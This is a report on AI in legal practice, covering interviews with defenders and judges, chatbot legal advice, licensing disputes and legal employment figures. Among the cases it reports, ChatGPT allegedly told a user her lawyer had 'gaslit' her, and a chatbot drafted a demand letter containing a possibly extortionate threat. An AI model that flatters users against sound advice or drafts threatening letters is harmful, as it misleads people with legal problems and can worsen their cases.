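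Software can also add to a defender's work in court. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), researchers interviewed 13 public defenders and four technologists about forensic software, including programs that analyze DNA evidence. The defenders said judges and jurors often trusted the results, partly because they trusted technology and partly because they didn't understand the statistics. A defender who doubts a result must learn how the program works and explain its weaknesses to a jury. As police use more AI, defenders will probably have to do this more often.

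Participants doubted AI's judgment on strategy partly because strategy depends on local knowledge. One said that people facing misdemeanor charges in Washington, D.C., have almost no reason to plead guilty, since the immediate penalties are minor and a plea leaves a lasting record. A defender in New Jersey described walking to five colleagues' offices to talk through a strategy. Two former defenders thought AI might have helped them early in their careers, before they had enough experience to do without it.

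### What happens in a client meeting

The Bellevue case shows that "client contact" includes many tasks. Suppose the driver first meets his lawyer in jail. The details of this meeting are invented.

The client has little reason to trust the lawyer, who is paid by the same government that is prosecuting him. The lawyer explains that their conversation is confidential, asks how he is and lets him tell the story in his own order. Then the lawyer asks harder questions, such as when the friend returned the car, who saw it, and why the client sped up when the police signaled. If the client wrote the messages about drug sales himself, a defense that blames the friend could fail at trial, so the lawyer needs to find out now. A lawyer who relied on an AI summary that left out the messages might not know to ask about them.

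Clients also leave out facts that they don't know are important. The driver in the researchers' example had recently tried to enter a drug program, but an insurance problem put him on a waiting list. He might mention this only as a complaint about his insurer, but it gives his lawyer a reason to ask for treatment instead of prison. One participant described a client whose father had been violent toward the family. Because of that history, the judge could choose a sentence of three to five years instead of five to ten.

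Participants thought people would be less likely to answer questions about treatment and violence at home honestly on a questionnaire than in conversation with a lawyer. They also thought a lawyer can tell from hesitation, posture and tone when to ask again. Law students learn this by making mistakes, for example when they realize from an awkward pause that they have phrased a question badly.

Suppose the prosecutor then offers a plea deal of two years, and the driver would get six if convicted at trial. If the lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 60%, the expected sentence at trial is 3.6 years, and the offer looks good. But the body camera footage has gaps in its sound during the search. If the lawyer sees an even chance that the judge will exclude the drugs, and the case would fail without them, the chance of conviction drops to 30% and the expected sentence to 1.8 years, which is less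 than the offer. The lawyer's advice therefore depends on what someone found in the video.

The average sentence isn't enough to decide whether a client should plead guilty. A client with a sick parent may prefer two certain years to a 30% risk of six, while another may refuse to plead guilty to something he says he didn't do. AI could do the arithmetic and explain it clearly, and one participant suggested using it to simplify letters to a sixth-grade reading level. The lawyer still has to notice whether the client has understood, and whether he is agreeing only because he is frightened.

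Participants were confident that clients wouldn't confide in a computer, but one complained that clients now bring in advice from ChatGPT, which the lawyer then has to talk them out of. Those clients must have told the chatbot something about their cases. Interviewing clients would be a better way to learn what they prefer than interviewing their lawyers. Clients who consult a chatbot may also be taking a risk, because attorney–client privilege may not cover the conversations and prosecutors could try to obtain them.

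Some of what defenders do for clients has little to do with law, such as finding them places in drug programs, arranging mental health care and making sure they enroll in school. Participants saw no meaningful use for AI in this work and wanted their offices to hire more social workers.

### Why most participants had not used AI at work

Everyone in the study had tried AI, but ten of the 17 had never used it professionally. They described four obstacles.

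One state defender said the county had to vet and approve every purchase. A private lawyer who takes appointed cases couldn't afford Westlaw and relied on a free database that came with state bar membership.

One office told its lawyers to avoid AI except in the two main commercial databases. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI, but one participant found these orders too vague to follow because they might cover autocorrect. Another said training courses focused on the dangers and taught few useful methods.

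Confidentiality was the main concern for all participants. Before handing over unredacted bank records or warrants that name informants, prosecutors sometimes require the defense to agree not to put them into AI systems, even for transcription. These agreements block AI use in the area where defenders most want it.

Nine participants found AI's output unhelpful or unreliable. One asked when a judge may order a mistrial because of events after the trial. The tool returned a decision from a case that had once had a mistrial, but the decision was about something else. Another asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense and got a plausible answer, but the case it cited didn't support that answer.

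Better models and search should reduce the last of these obstacles. Cheong and colleagues suggest that offices could ease cost and confidentiality problems by running free, open models on their own computers, since capable ones now fit on an ordinary laptop. Offices would need technical staff for this, and many can't hire enough lawyers. An agreement with prosecutors that bans AI would also cover models run on an office's own computers, until prosecutors agreed to change it.

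AI use was already common elsewhere in the profession. Of the 22 legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, 20 listed a commercial AI assistant such as ChatGPT among their tools. The 22 included academics and support staff, few of whom would have faced a prosecutor's ban on AI.

### Judges and other legal workers

Judges draw a similar line between documents and decisions, but where they draw it depends on the court. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three hour-long focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The Supreme Court judges said they write their judgments themselves and would not want AI to do it. But they would happily let it set out the facts of a case, which lower courts have already established and which they find tedious to repeat. In a trial court, establishing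 the facts is the main job, because it depends on who is telling the truth. The one county court judge in the groups firmly thought that humans should do it.

The judges gave another reason for keeping human judges, one that doesn't depend on what AI can do. One said a trial helps losers accept the result because they feel heard. Another imagined society insisting, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to take children from their families: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." But the judges were open to letting AI resolve a £500 dispute over a used car. One said that people in England and Wales bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. In *AI Systems in the Judiciary*, Dhungel and Beute (2024) also found judges willing to automate routine orders and checks on who qualifies for legal aid, but divided over software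 that scores how risky a person is.

For *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) paid 50 legal professionals and 50 other citizens, half in the European Union and half in the United States, to write a short story about a legal dispute set five years in the future. The stories were written in March and April 2025, and the rules barred writers from using AI. After detection software flagged some stories and the researchers asked about them, 19 people, including seven legal professionals, withdrew theirs.

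Unlike the public defenders, many of these writers imagined AI advising clients directly. Some expected good, cheap advice and others expected harmful mistakes. In one story by an American legal professional, software translates and summarizes an asylum seeker's account but understates what happened to her. The paralegal trusts the summary, and the client loses her case. The professionals' stories contained more uses of AI than the citizens' (94 against 66, counting each broad type once per story). Twelve of the 50 professionals wrote about case management, such as assigning files to staff, but no citizen did, probably because people outside the profession don't see that work.

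### Commercial firms, before and after chatbots

For *Augmented Lawyering*, Armour, Parnham and Sako conducted 52 interviews in Britain between January 2019 and July 2020 with staff of large law firms, companies' legal departments and other legal service providers. They concluded that AI would take over repeated tasks, while people would keep doing one-off work and dealing with clients.

Part of their reasoning no longer holds. The AI of the time, such as predictive coding, needed examples that lawyers had labeled, so it was worthwhile only for repeated work. A language model can draft an unusual clause from a written instruction, so being new no longer protects a task from automation. Their other reason was that software didn't understand what people meant in a social situation. The defenders said something similar five years later, though models have improved at that too.

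Armour and colleagues also found that making AI work inside a law firm took lawyers, data specialists and project managers together. Firms had trouble recruiting the non-lawyers because only lawyers could become partners. This obstacle came from how firms are organized, so measuring what AI can do would not reveal it.

The Practice's *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on 50 interviews with companies' chief lawyers, law firm partners and executives. Some legal departments now try using AI on every matter before deciding whether to call a law firm, and often decide they don't need to. According to the interviews, clients still want to buy trust, judgment and someone to "take the liability instead of me." The writer also runs workshops that teach lawyers such skills, which may help explain the emphasis on them.

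| Study | Participants | Date | Work they expected people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour and colleagues | Staff of commercial legal providers | Interviews 2019–20 | One-off work; dealing with clients |
| Solovey and colleagues | 12 British judges | Published 2025 | Finding facts; serious decisions |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 100 story writers | Spring 2025 | No agreement |
| Cheong and colleagues | 17 US defense professionals | March 2025–March 2026 | Client meetings, court, strategy |
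| The Practice | 50 lawyers and executives | Published 2026 | Judgment, trust, responsibility |

The four interview studies support using AI for large volumes of text and leaving the important decisions to people. Only the last is recent enough to reflect much experience with current AI tools, and its participants describe more work moving away from lawyers than participants in the other three.

### How interviews improve estimates

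Exposure scores are based on lists of tasks, and interviews can show what those lists leave out. O*NET has one list for all lawyers. It includes gathering evidence but has no entry for searching hours of video or finding a client a place in drug treatment. Interviews also show which tasks depend on one another and what stops lawyers from using a tool that works.

Suppose a public defender spends 14 hours of a 40-hour week on evidence and 6 on research and writing. If AI halved the time spent on evidence and cut research and writing time by a third, it would save 9 hours, or about 23% of the week.

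| Adjustment | Hours saved | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 23% |
| Agreements with prosecutors ban AI for half the evidence | 5.5 | 14% |
| The lawyer, having read only summaries, also needs an extra hour to prepare for clients and court | 4.5 | 11% |

Saving 4.5 hours a week adds up to 225 hours over 50 weeks. A defender with 525 cases could spend about 26 more minutes on each. That would help clients without reducing jobs, but a county short of money could instead assign each defender more cases and hire fewer lawyers. A private firm needs new clients to fill the time AI saves, but public defenders already have far too many, so their jobs depend more on budgets than on demand.

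Interviews can't supply the numbers for such a calculation. Cheong and colleagues asked participants to rank the five areas by time, but they don't report hours. Armour and colleagues instead used their interviews to form hypotheses, which they then tested in a survey. Lawyers who worked closely with other kinds of professionals were indeed more likely to use AI, and lawyers in partnerships were less likely to. The BLS remark that clients may prefer a person has not been tested in this way.

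### Lawyers as judges of their own work

These studies are small. They draw on the 17 defense professionals, the 12 judges, 20 German judges interviewed by Dhungel and Heine for *Cui bono?*, and 16 interviews across several fields in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). Samples of this size can identify the kinds of work lawyers do, which is why the five areas stopped changing after ten interviews, but they can't reliably show how common an opinion is. Ten of the 17 defense professionals did not use AI at work. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, which they weren't, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 36% to 78%.

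Who gets interviewed can skew the results in either direction. Armour and colleagues acknowledge that organizations agreed to talk mostly when they felt their use of AI had gone well. The Princeton researchers mainly interviewed people with time to spare. More than a third were professors, who worried a good deal about students losing skills.

Many participants also had little experience with the tools they were assessing. The British judges described AI inventing cases and writing summaries that reversed a decision's meaning, and one said the risk meant "you wouldn't dream" of relying on it. In a survey cited by *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60% of 112 responding US federal judges said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. The countries differ, and judges who use AI may have been more likely to respond, but views from early 2025 are weak evidence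 of what judges do now. New York's courts already let judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

The most serious problem with these interviews is that lawyers have an interest in how much of their work AI can take over. The Princeton researchers asked participants what work they would always want to do themselves, even if AI could help. The answers show what lawyers value, which may not be what AI does badly. Participants most wanted to keep court work and strategy, which are also central to how they see themselves. One said of arguing in court, "That's where the lawyer comes in." The work they were willing to give up was mostly tedious.

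Legal professionals' testimony is strongest on matters they can observe, such as what prosecutors' agreements forbid or how a client reacts to a question. It is weaker on what AI will never do, which is better tested directly. Contini et al. (2024) both interviewed Italian magistrates and observed their deliberations, so they did not rely only on the magistrates' own accounts. One of the British judges proposed giving AI to half of a group of judges and comparing how often higher courts overturned each half's decisions. Another replied that collecting enough data would take 500 years.

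*Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment, under nearly identical conditions. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. Its decisions closely resembled those of law students in the same research, whom few people would want as judges. The British judges said their job includes noticing when logic leads to an unjust result, so a judge who departs from precedent may be making a mistake or doing the job well. The experiment measured how often judges departed from the law, but not which departures were wise.

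## Legal advice to people without a lawyer

The lawyers in those interviews were confident that clients want to deal with a person, but they were thinking mostly of clients who already had a lawyer. Many people with legal problems don't have one, and a chatbot may be the only adviser they can afford, so their choices are a better test of that belief.

In the United States, low-income people get no help, or too little, with 92% of their civil (non-criminal) legal problems. *Credible, Not Always Correct* takes that figure from a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid.

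The best figures on how many people ask a chatbot about legal problems come from Britain. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey that the legal charity ran with university researchers from December 2025 to January 2026. Of 3,287 people, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. *65% Use AI Legal Advice, But Accuracy Concerns Remain* (Hollenbeck, 2026) gives a figure of 65% for Americans, but it covers people who have ever asked a chatbot for legal help, and Hollenbeck writes for a transcription company.

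Of the British chatbot users, 6% relied on the chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, such as family, search engines and government websites, while other people with disputes used 1.9. Seventy-seven of the chatbot users shared their conversations with the researchers. Some wanted a complaint letter rewritten or a lawyer's email put into plain language. One person asked for a script to read out on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had already left. Another asked whether it was acceptable that their solicitor had checked a building's height on Google Maps.

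Some people also told the chatbot that they were frightened and asked for reassurance, which lawyers tend to list among the things that only a person can give. Of the 153 Reddit accounts in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, 18 described AI as a source of emotional support.

### Whether people trust advice from AI

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested whether people would act on legal advice from AI. They wrote 18 short questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modeled on real ones from a Reddit forum. Each question got a one-paragraph answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and another from one of three specialist lawyers. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

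| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Both times the researchers hid the source, participants rated ChatGPT's advice higher than the lawyers', by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers showed the source, the difference was not statistically significant. Learning that a lawyer had written the advice seems to have raised its rating by about half a point, enough to roughly match ChatGPT's rating but not exceed it. This estimate is rough because it compares two different groups of people.

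In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how sure they were that a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than by guessing. Given one answer by a lawyer and one by an AI, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers did not check whether the advice was right. In one of their examples, someone building a metal fence said the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying and consulting a specialist. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material, except in places such as conservation areas. A reader who doesn't know planning law can't tell which answer is more useful. ChatGPT's answers also scored as harder to read on a standard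 formula, and the researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

These experiments support only the conclusion that people show little aversion to AI when the advice is one paragraph about a stranger's everyday problem. The participants had no house or visa at stake, did not talk to the adviser and paid no bill. In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of people said they would be likely to ask a language model for legal advice, but the share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. Opinions also varied widely in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public attitudes. One respondent would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another would use it to catch points that people had overlooked.

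People who use AI for their own legal problems don't seem to check its advice much. The writers mention verifying it with another model, a legal source or a professional in only 17.3% of the Reddit accounts, and ask other Reddit users to assess it in about a fifth. Some may have checked without mentioning it.

### When the user leaves out facts

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) looked at what chatbots tell people in more serious trouble. They took 65 court cases in which someone without a law license had given legal help on immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure or family matters. They rewrote each client's situation in the first person and sent it to 23 chatbots, with three successive requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers. With repetitions, this produced 26,910 responses.

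By the standards of those courts, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the responses, and it agreed with the researchers less often than they agreed with each other. Newer chatbots gave advice more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. In its 2023 guidelines, Anthropic told Claude to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, while in its 2026 guidelines it compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The models differ in other ways too, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole change. Still, 81% of responses suggested seeing a lawyer or legal aid group, though chatbots did this less often after the first exchange.

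Four attorneys then read ten conversations each. They complained mainly about questions the chatbots failed to ask, and less about the false citations that worry courts. People tend to mention broken bones after a car accident, so a competent lawyer also asks about signs of brain or nerve injury, but chatbots including Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, several chatbots, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney who handles foreclosures said the first task is to understand the owner's finances, because delaying the sale may be pointless, or may help only if it gives the owner time to sell the house for more.

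In both cases the user asks a clear question and gets an answer, but the correct answer depends on facts the user didn't know to mention. Public defenders described the same problem in their first meetings with clients. Better models may learn to ask for such facts. But the attorneys also objected that chatbots told users what to do without setting out their choices, which professional rules require lawyers to do.

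The review is limited because four attorneys read 40 conversations, some of them with small or old models, and knew that a machine had written the answers. They also had no answers from an ordinary lawyer on the same facts for comparison. Many of the people in question would otherwise have had no advice. But the attorneys described some advice that could leave someone worse off than no advice, such as an immigration filing that alerts officials who want to deport the person. One chatbot drafted a demand letter with a threat that an attorney said might amount to extortion.

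*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI use in complaints by people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts. It scored the complaints for three traits of AI prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. High-scoring complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest. The difference in how often plaintiffs won was too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't prove that AI harmed anyone's case, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it and the score can't establish whether a particular person did.

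### What licensing rules forbid

US rules on the unauthorized practice of law generally let anyone explain the law but only lawyers apply it to someone's situation. For example, anyone may tell a tenant that eviction suits have a response deadline, but telling a particular tenant to argue that the landlord accepted late rent is legal advice. The rules bind the adviser, not the person who needs help, because people may represent themselves. A person who files a document that ChatGPT wrote has therefore not broken these rules, though OpenAI may have.

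*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a case now before a federal court in Illinois. The insurer, Nippon Life, says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later to reopen it. He told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She allegedly gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and then made more than 60 court filings, which the insurer says ChatGPT wrote.

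OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't practice law because it is a tool, not a person. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. Kalish thinks a friend who had given the same help would clearly have broken the law. The case was still pending in October 2026. If the insurer's account is right, Dela Torre preferred the chatbot to a human adviser who had told her the truth, which is a counterexample to the belief that clients want a human adviser. The rules exist to protect people in her position, but the insurer brought the case. Similarly, Escher and colleagues note that complaints about unauthorized practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers.

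Someone who follows bad advice from an unlicensed source usually can't sue for malpractice, because only a lawyer owes a client the professional duties such a lawsuit depends on. The duty to keep a client's secrets also applies only to lawyers. Attorney–client privilege, which stops courts from forcing a client or lawyer to reveal what they discussed, doesn't ordinarily cover conversations with a chatbot.

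Whether a litigant's AI records are protected from disclosure can depend on the details of the case, and two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over records of her AI use, because a separate rule shields a party's own preparations for trial. Neither decision binds other courts.

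In a law firm's survey of 1,000 people, described in KEYT's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*, half of the AI users didn't know that a court could demand their conversations. The firm had an interest in alarming readers, so the figure is only a rough guide. In the tests by Escher and colleagues, several chatbots asked users whether they or a relative had been deported before, information an immigrant might not want on record.

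### Where New York, South Carolina and England stand

The best-known challenge to the US rules concerns human volunteers. *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan by the nonprofit Upsolve to train non-lawyers, such as the Rev. John Udo-Okon, to give free advice to New Yorkers whom debt collectors have sued. The state already offers a checkbox form for responding to these lawsuits, but one box refers to "laches," a legal term for waiting too long to bring a claim. A non-lawyer who advises someone on whether to check it could face up to four years in jail, according to *Upsolve v. Letitia James* by the Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve.

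Upsolve argued that the ban violated its right to free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2025 that the law needed to meet only an intermediate level of scrutiny, because it targets the purpose and circumstances of legal advice, not a viewpoint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Kaplan, the trial judge, dismissed the case in March 2026, finding that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal later that month.

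Upsolve's advocates had to stop, and the group said it would appeal again (Pro Bono Institute, *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, 2026). A new appeal appears to be under way, because *Upsolve v. James* (Berry and Greenberg, 2026) announced in June that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had filed a brief supporting Upsolve. New Yorkers can still ask ChatGPT about laches now that the pastor can't advise them, although the reasoning that stopped the pastor could apply to the chatbot too.

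South Carolina has been more permissive. In early 2024, its Supreme Court let the state NAACP, a civil rights group, run a program that trains community members to help tenants facing eviction. Pro Bono Institute's July 2026 review still contrasts South Carolina with New York. The exception covers only human advocates in eviction cases, so it doesn't help a company with a chatbot. Texas did make an exception for software. After a federal court held in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, was practicing law, the legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer. That wording might cover a chatbot, but few states have updated their rules for chatbots specifically, according to Escher and colleagues.

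England, by contrast, lets unlicensed people give legal advice and restricts only certain activities, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms, approved Garfield, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A business uploads its contract and invoices, and the software writes the letters and court documents. More than 600 claims had begun this way by mid-2026, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

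LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* quotes the regulator's conditions for approving Garfield. The system can take a step only with the client's approval, named solicitors are accountable for whatever it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At its launch, the firm had about 15 staff, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

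The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a freelancer who was owed fees by a hospitality business won £7,000 with Garfield's help. The software prepared the case, but a barrister argued it in court, according to The Lawyer Portal (2026).

Garfield works for people who say they are owed money, while Upsolve wanted to help people facing such claims. A creditor has the invoice and knows what it wants, so the software needs to ask few questions. A debtor may have a defense without knowing it, such as the debt being too old, so someone has to ask questions to find it. This would make debtors harder for AI to help even if the same rules applied to both sides.

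### Three reasons for keeping a person

People may still need a human adviser because they prefer one, because the law requires one, or because AI does the job worse. How strong each reason is depends on what the person stands to lose.

| Reason | Simple matter, such as a landlord keeping a deposit | High-stakes matter, such as deportation or losing a home |
|---|---|---|
| The client prefers a person | Weak | Plausible but barely tested |
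| The law requires a person | Only to speak or act for someone else | The same |
| AI does worse | Little evidence either way | Some evidence, mostly about missing facts |

The evidence on whether people prefer lawyers to AI is weakest for high-stakes cases, where the argument for lawyers most depends on it. Schneiders and colleagues used everyday problems, and none of the experiments covered here gave people a real choice of adviser when their home or freedom was at risk. Garfield's founder expects clients with larger claims to want human lawyers, but that is a prediction. People who can't afford a lawyer may use a chatbot because it is free, even if they would prefer a lawyer, so their choice also reveals little about preference.

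The legal reason is the easiest to establish but the most limited. No US rule makes someone with a deposit dispute or a deportation case hire a lawyer. The rules restrict who else may help, so they protect lawyers from competition by volunteers and companies, but not from people who use a chatbot to do the work themselves. England's conditions for Garfield require human involvement, though a few solicitors can be responsible for hundreds of claims.

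For serious matters, the best-supported reason for caution today is that AI does worse. The attorneys found problems with missing facts in current models as well as old ones, and people with the most to lose are the least able to spot the gap. For simple matters, a clear letter may be all that someone needs. One Reddit user said a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Results seem to depend on whether the other side has a lawyer, though. Reddit users reported a good result in half of the disputes between two people without lawyers, but in only about a quarter of those where the other person had one. These results are self-reported, and people probably post their successes more readily than their failures.

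### New cases or lost clients

The spread of chatbots has coincided with more people going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in federal civil cases, excluding prisoners, rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Zhang and colleagues compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, reasoning that AI should affect prisoners less because they can't easily use it. The share of cases with a self-represented party rose 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. Some of the largest increases came in cases that involve a lot of drafting, which fits their model of how people choose between hiring a lawyer, representing themselves and giving up.

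The number of cases with lawyers fell much less than the number without them rose:

| Federal civil cases per quarter, average | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +2,271 |
| Plaintiff with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −1,017 |

Even if every missing case with a lawyer had instead been filed without one, that would explain less than half of the increase in cases without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson doubts that this happened. Civil rights cases rose both with and without lawyers, and in another large category, cases with lawyers began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Zhang and colleagues also found that household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

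These are federal lawsuits, but most people's legal problems never reach a federal court. In the British survey, which covers a wider range of problems, 33.9% of chatbot users with a dispute had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of other people with a dispute. If chatbots caused the whole gap, solicitors lost about 25 of the roughly 640 clients they would otherwise have had in the sample, or 4%. If half of all people with disputes used chatbots and the gap stayed the same, the loss would be about 12%. The true effect could be smaller, because chatbot users were younger and more often employed than the others, and may have had different problems.

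The new users are also not mainly the people with the least help. After ChatGPT's release, the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fees were waived by federal courts because of low income fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. In Britain, women, older people and those without jobs were less likely to ask a chatbot. Services like these therefore seem to reach many people who would have gone without a lawyer, but fewer of the people legal aid is meant to serve.

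Some of the new cases also create work for lawyers. A company usually needs a lawyer to respond to a lawsuit, even if the person suing doesn't have one. Nippon Life's lawyers had to handle more than 60 filings over a claim that the company thought it had settled.

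## Law-firm hiring and legal employment since 2023

Legal employment in the United States is growing, so the figures do not so far show AI taking much work away from lawyers and their staff. The legal services industry had 1,245,200 employees in July 2026, 21,700 (1.8%) more than a year earlier, according to Mehta (2026), *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. In the same month, employment across the whole economy fell by 23,000. The industry gained about 2,000 jobs in September, according to Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*, and 2,400 in October, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

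Other figures show declines. The largest US firms hired 7.5% fewer graduates from the class of 2025, and advertisements for British paralegals have reportedly fallen by about 60% since 2023. These figures can all be right because each counts different people.

### What the employment total counts

The BLS series covers employees of businesses that sell legal services, mostly law firms. It doesn't separate lawyers from paralegals and secretaries, or beginners from experienced staff. A lawyer on a bank's payroll is counted under banking employment. If a company hires two lawyers and stops using its law firm, legal services employment may fall even though no legal work has disappeared.

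BLS also revises the series. In January 2026, FRED's *All Employees, Legal Services* (2026), a page of the Federal Reserve's economic database, put the industry at 1,203,800 jobs in August 2025. The later figure for July 2025, which Mehta uses, is 1,223,500. The revision added roughly 20,000 jobs, nearly as many as the industry gained over the following year. It doesn't distort the 1.8% growth rate, because both of the figures behind that rate come from the revised series, but comparing July 2026 with an older report would show roughly double the real increase.

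Growth of 1.8% is fast for this industry. According to *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records* (Brown, 2026), employment peaked at just under 1.18 million in May 2007, fell sharply in the following recession and took nearly 15 years to recover. The July 2026 total is only about 5% above that peak.

### New graduates at the largest firms

The graduate figures come from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which tracks where each law school class is working ten months after graduation. The totals below are from Gray and Taylor's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026), and the federal figures are from Leipold's *The Job Market for New Law Grads*.

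| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Jobs of all kinds | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Jobs in private practice | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Jobs at firms of more than 500 lawyers | about 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Federal government jobs, except with judges | nearly 1,100 | about 690 | −37% |

The fall in graduate hiring at the largest firms was the first since the class of 2014. But the graduating class shrank almost as fast, so these firms employed about 18% of graduates in both years. They also hired two-thirds more graduates than in 2014, when they hired about 3,950.

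Much of the overall fall is unrelated to AI. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025 and cut funding to many nonprofit groups. Federal and public interest employers together hired about 885 fewer graduates, a third of the total decline.

AI is also unlikely to be the main cause of the fall at the largest firms, because those firms chose most of the class of 2025 in 2023. They recruit students about two years before graduation, for a summer program between the second and third years of law school. According to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026), 97% of these summer associates receive a job offer, and nearly 90% of those accept.

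| Graduating class | When firms recruited | Summer program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 9 students per office, down from 10 |
| 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 8 students per office |
| 2027 | 2025 | 2026 | Total offers up 0.4%; students accepted 52% of them, up from 49% |

The 2023 recruiting season was the weakest since the recession of 2007–09, according to Above the Law's *Biglaw Summer Associate Recruiting Leaves OCI in the Dust* (2025). ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and the trial with Minnesota students that summer found that GPT-4 saved about a fifth of the time on typical junior tasks. Firms had also just come out of a post-pandemic hiring boom, which gave them a reason unrelated to AI to slow down. Leipold, who ran NALP for 18 years, blames uncertainty about generative AI for the contraction. That explanation fits the class of 2026 better than the class of 2025.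 LSAC, which runs the law school admission test, reports that summer classes at the largest firms in 2025 were the smallest since 2012, and it lists AI as one of several uncertainties for firms.

The class of 2027 may do better. If NALP surveyed much the same offices in both years, slightly more offers and a higher acceptance rate mean that 6% to 7% more students accepted a place for summer 2026. That would be surprising if AI were steadily removing the need for new lawyers, although the median office made only four offers, a record low.

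Firms also increasingly hire experienced associates, known as laterals, from one another. In a survey that Mehta cites, 141 US and Canadian firms hired 3,296 laterals and 3,039 beginners in 2025. Most large firms plan to prioritize laterals through 2027, according to a Citigroup and Hildebrandt report that Above the Law describes. But this preference is older than ChatGPT. SurePoint's *Law School to Law Firm* (2026) finds that laterals made up 51.4% of associate hires at the 200 highest-earning US firms in 2025 and outnumbered beginners in six of the last eight years.

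### Advertisements for British paralegals

The 60% figure comes from GenieAI, a British legal technology company, which counted job listings on three websites. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports the results:

| Listings in the UK | Past year | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | −21% | −61% |
| Legal secretaries | −37% | −41% |
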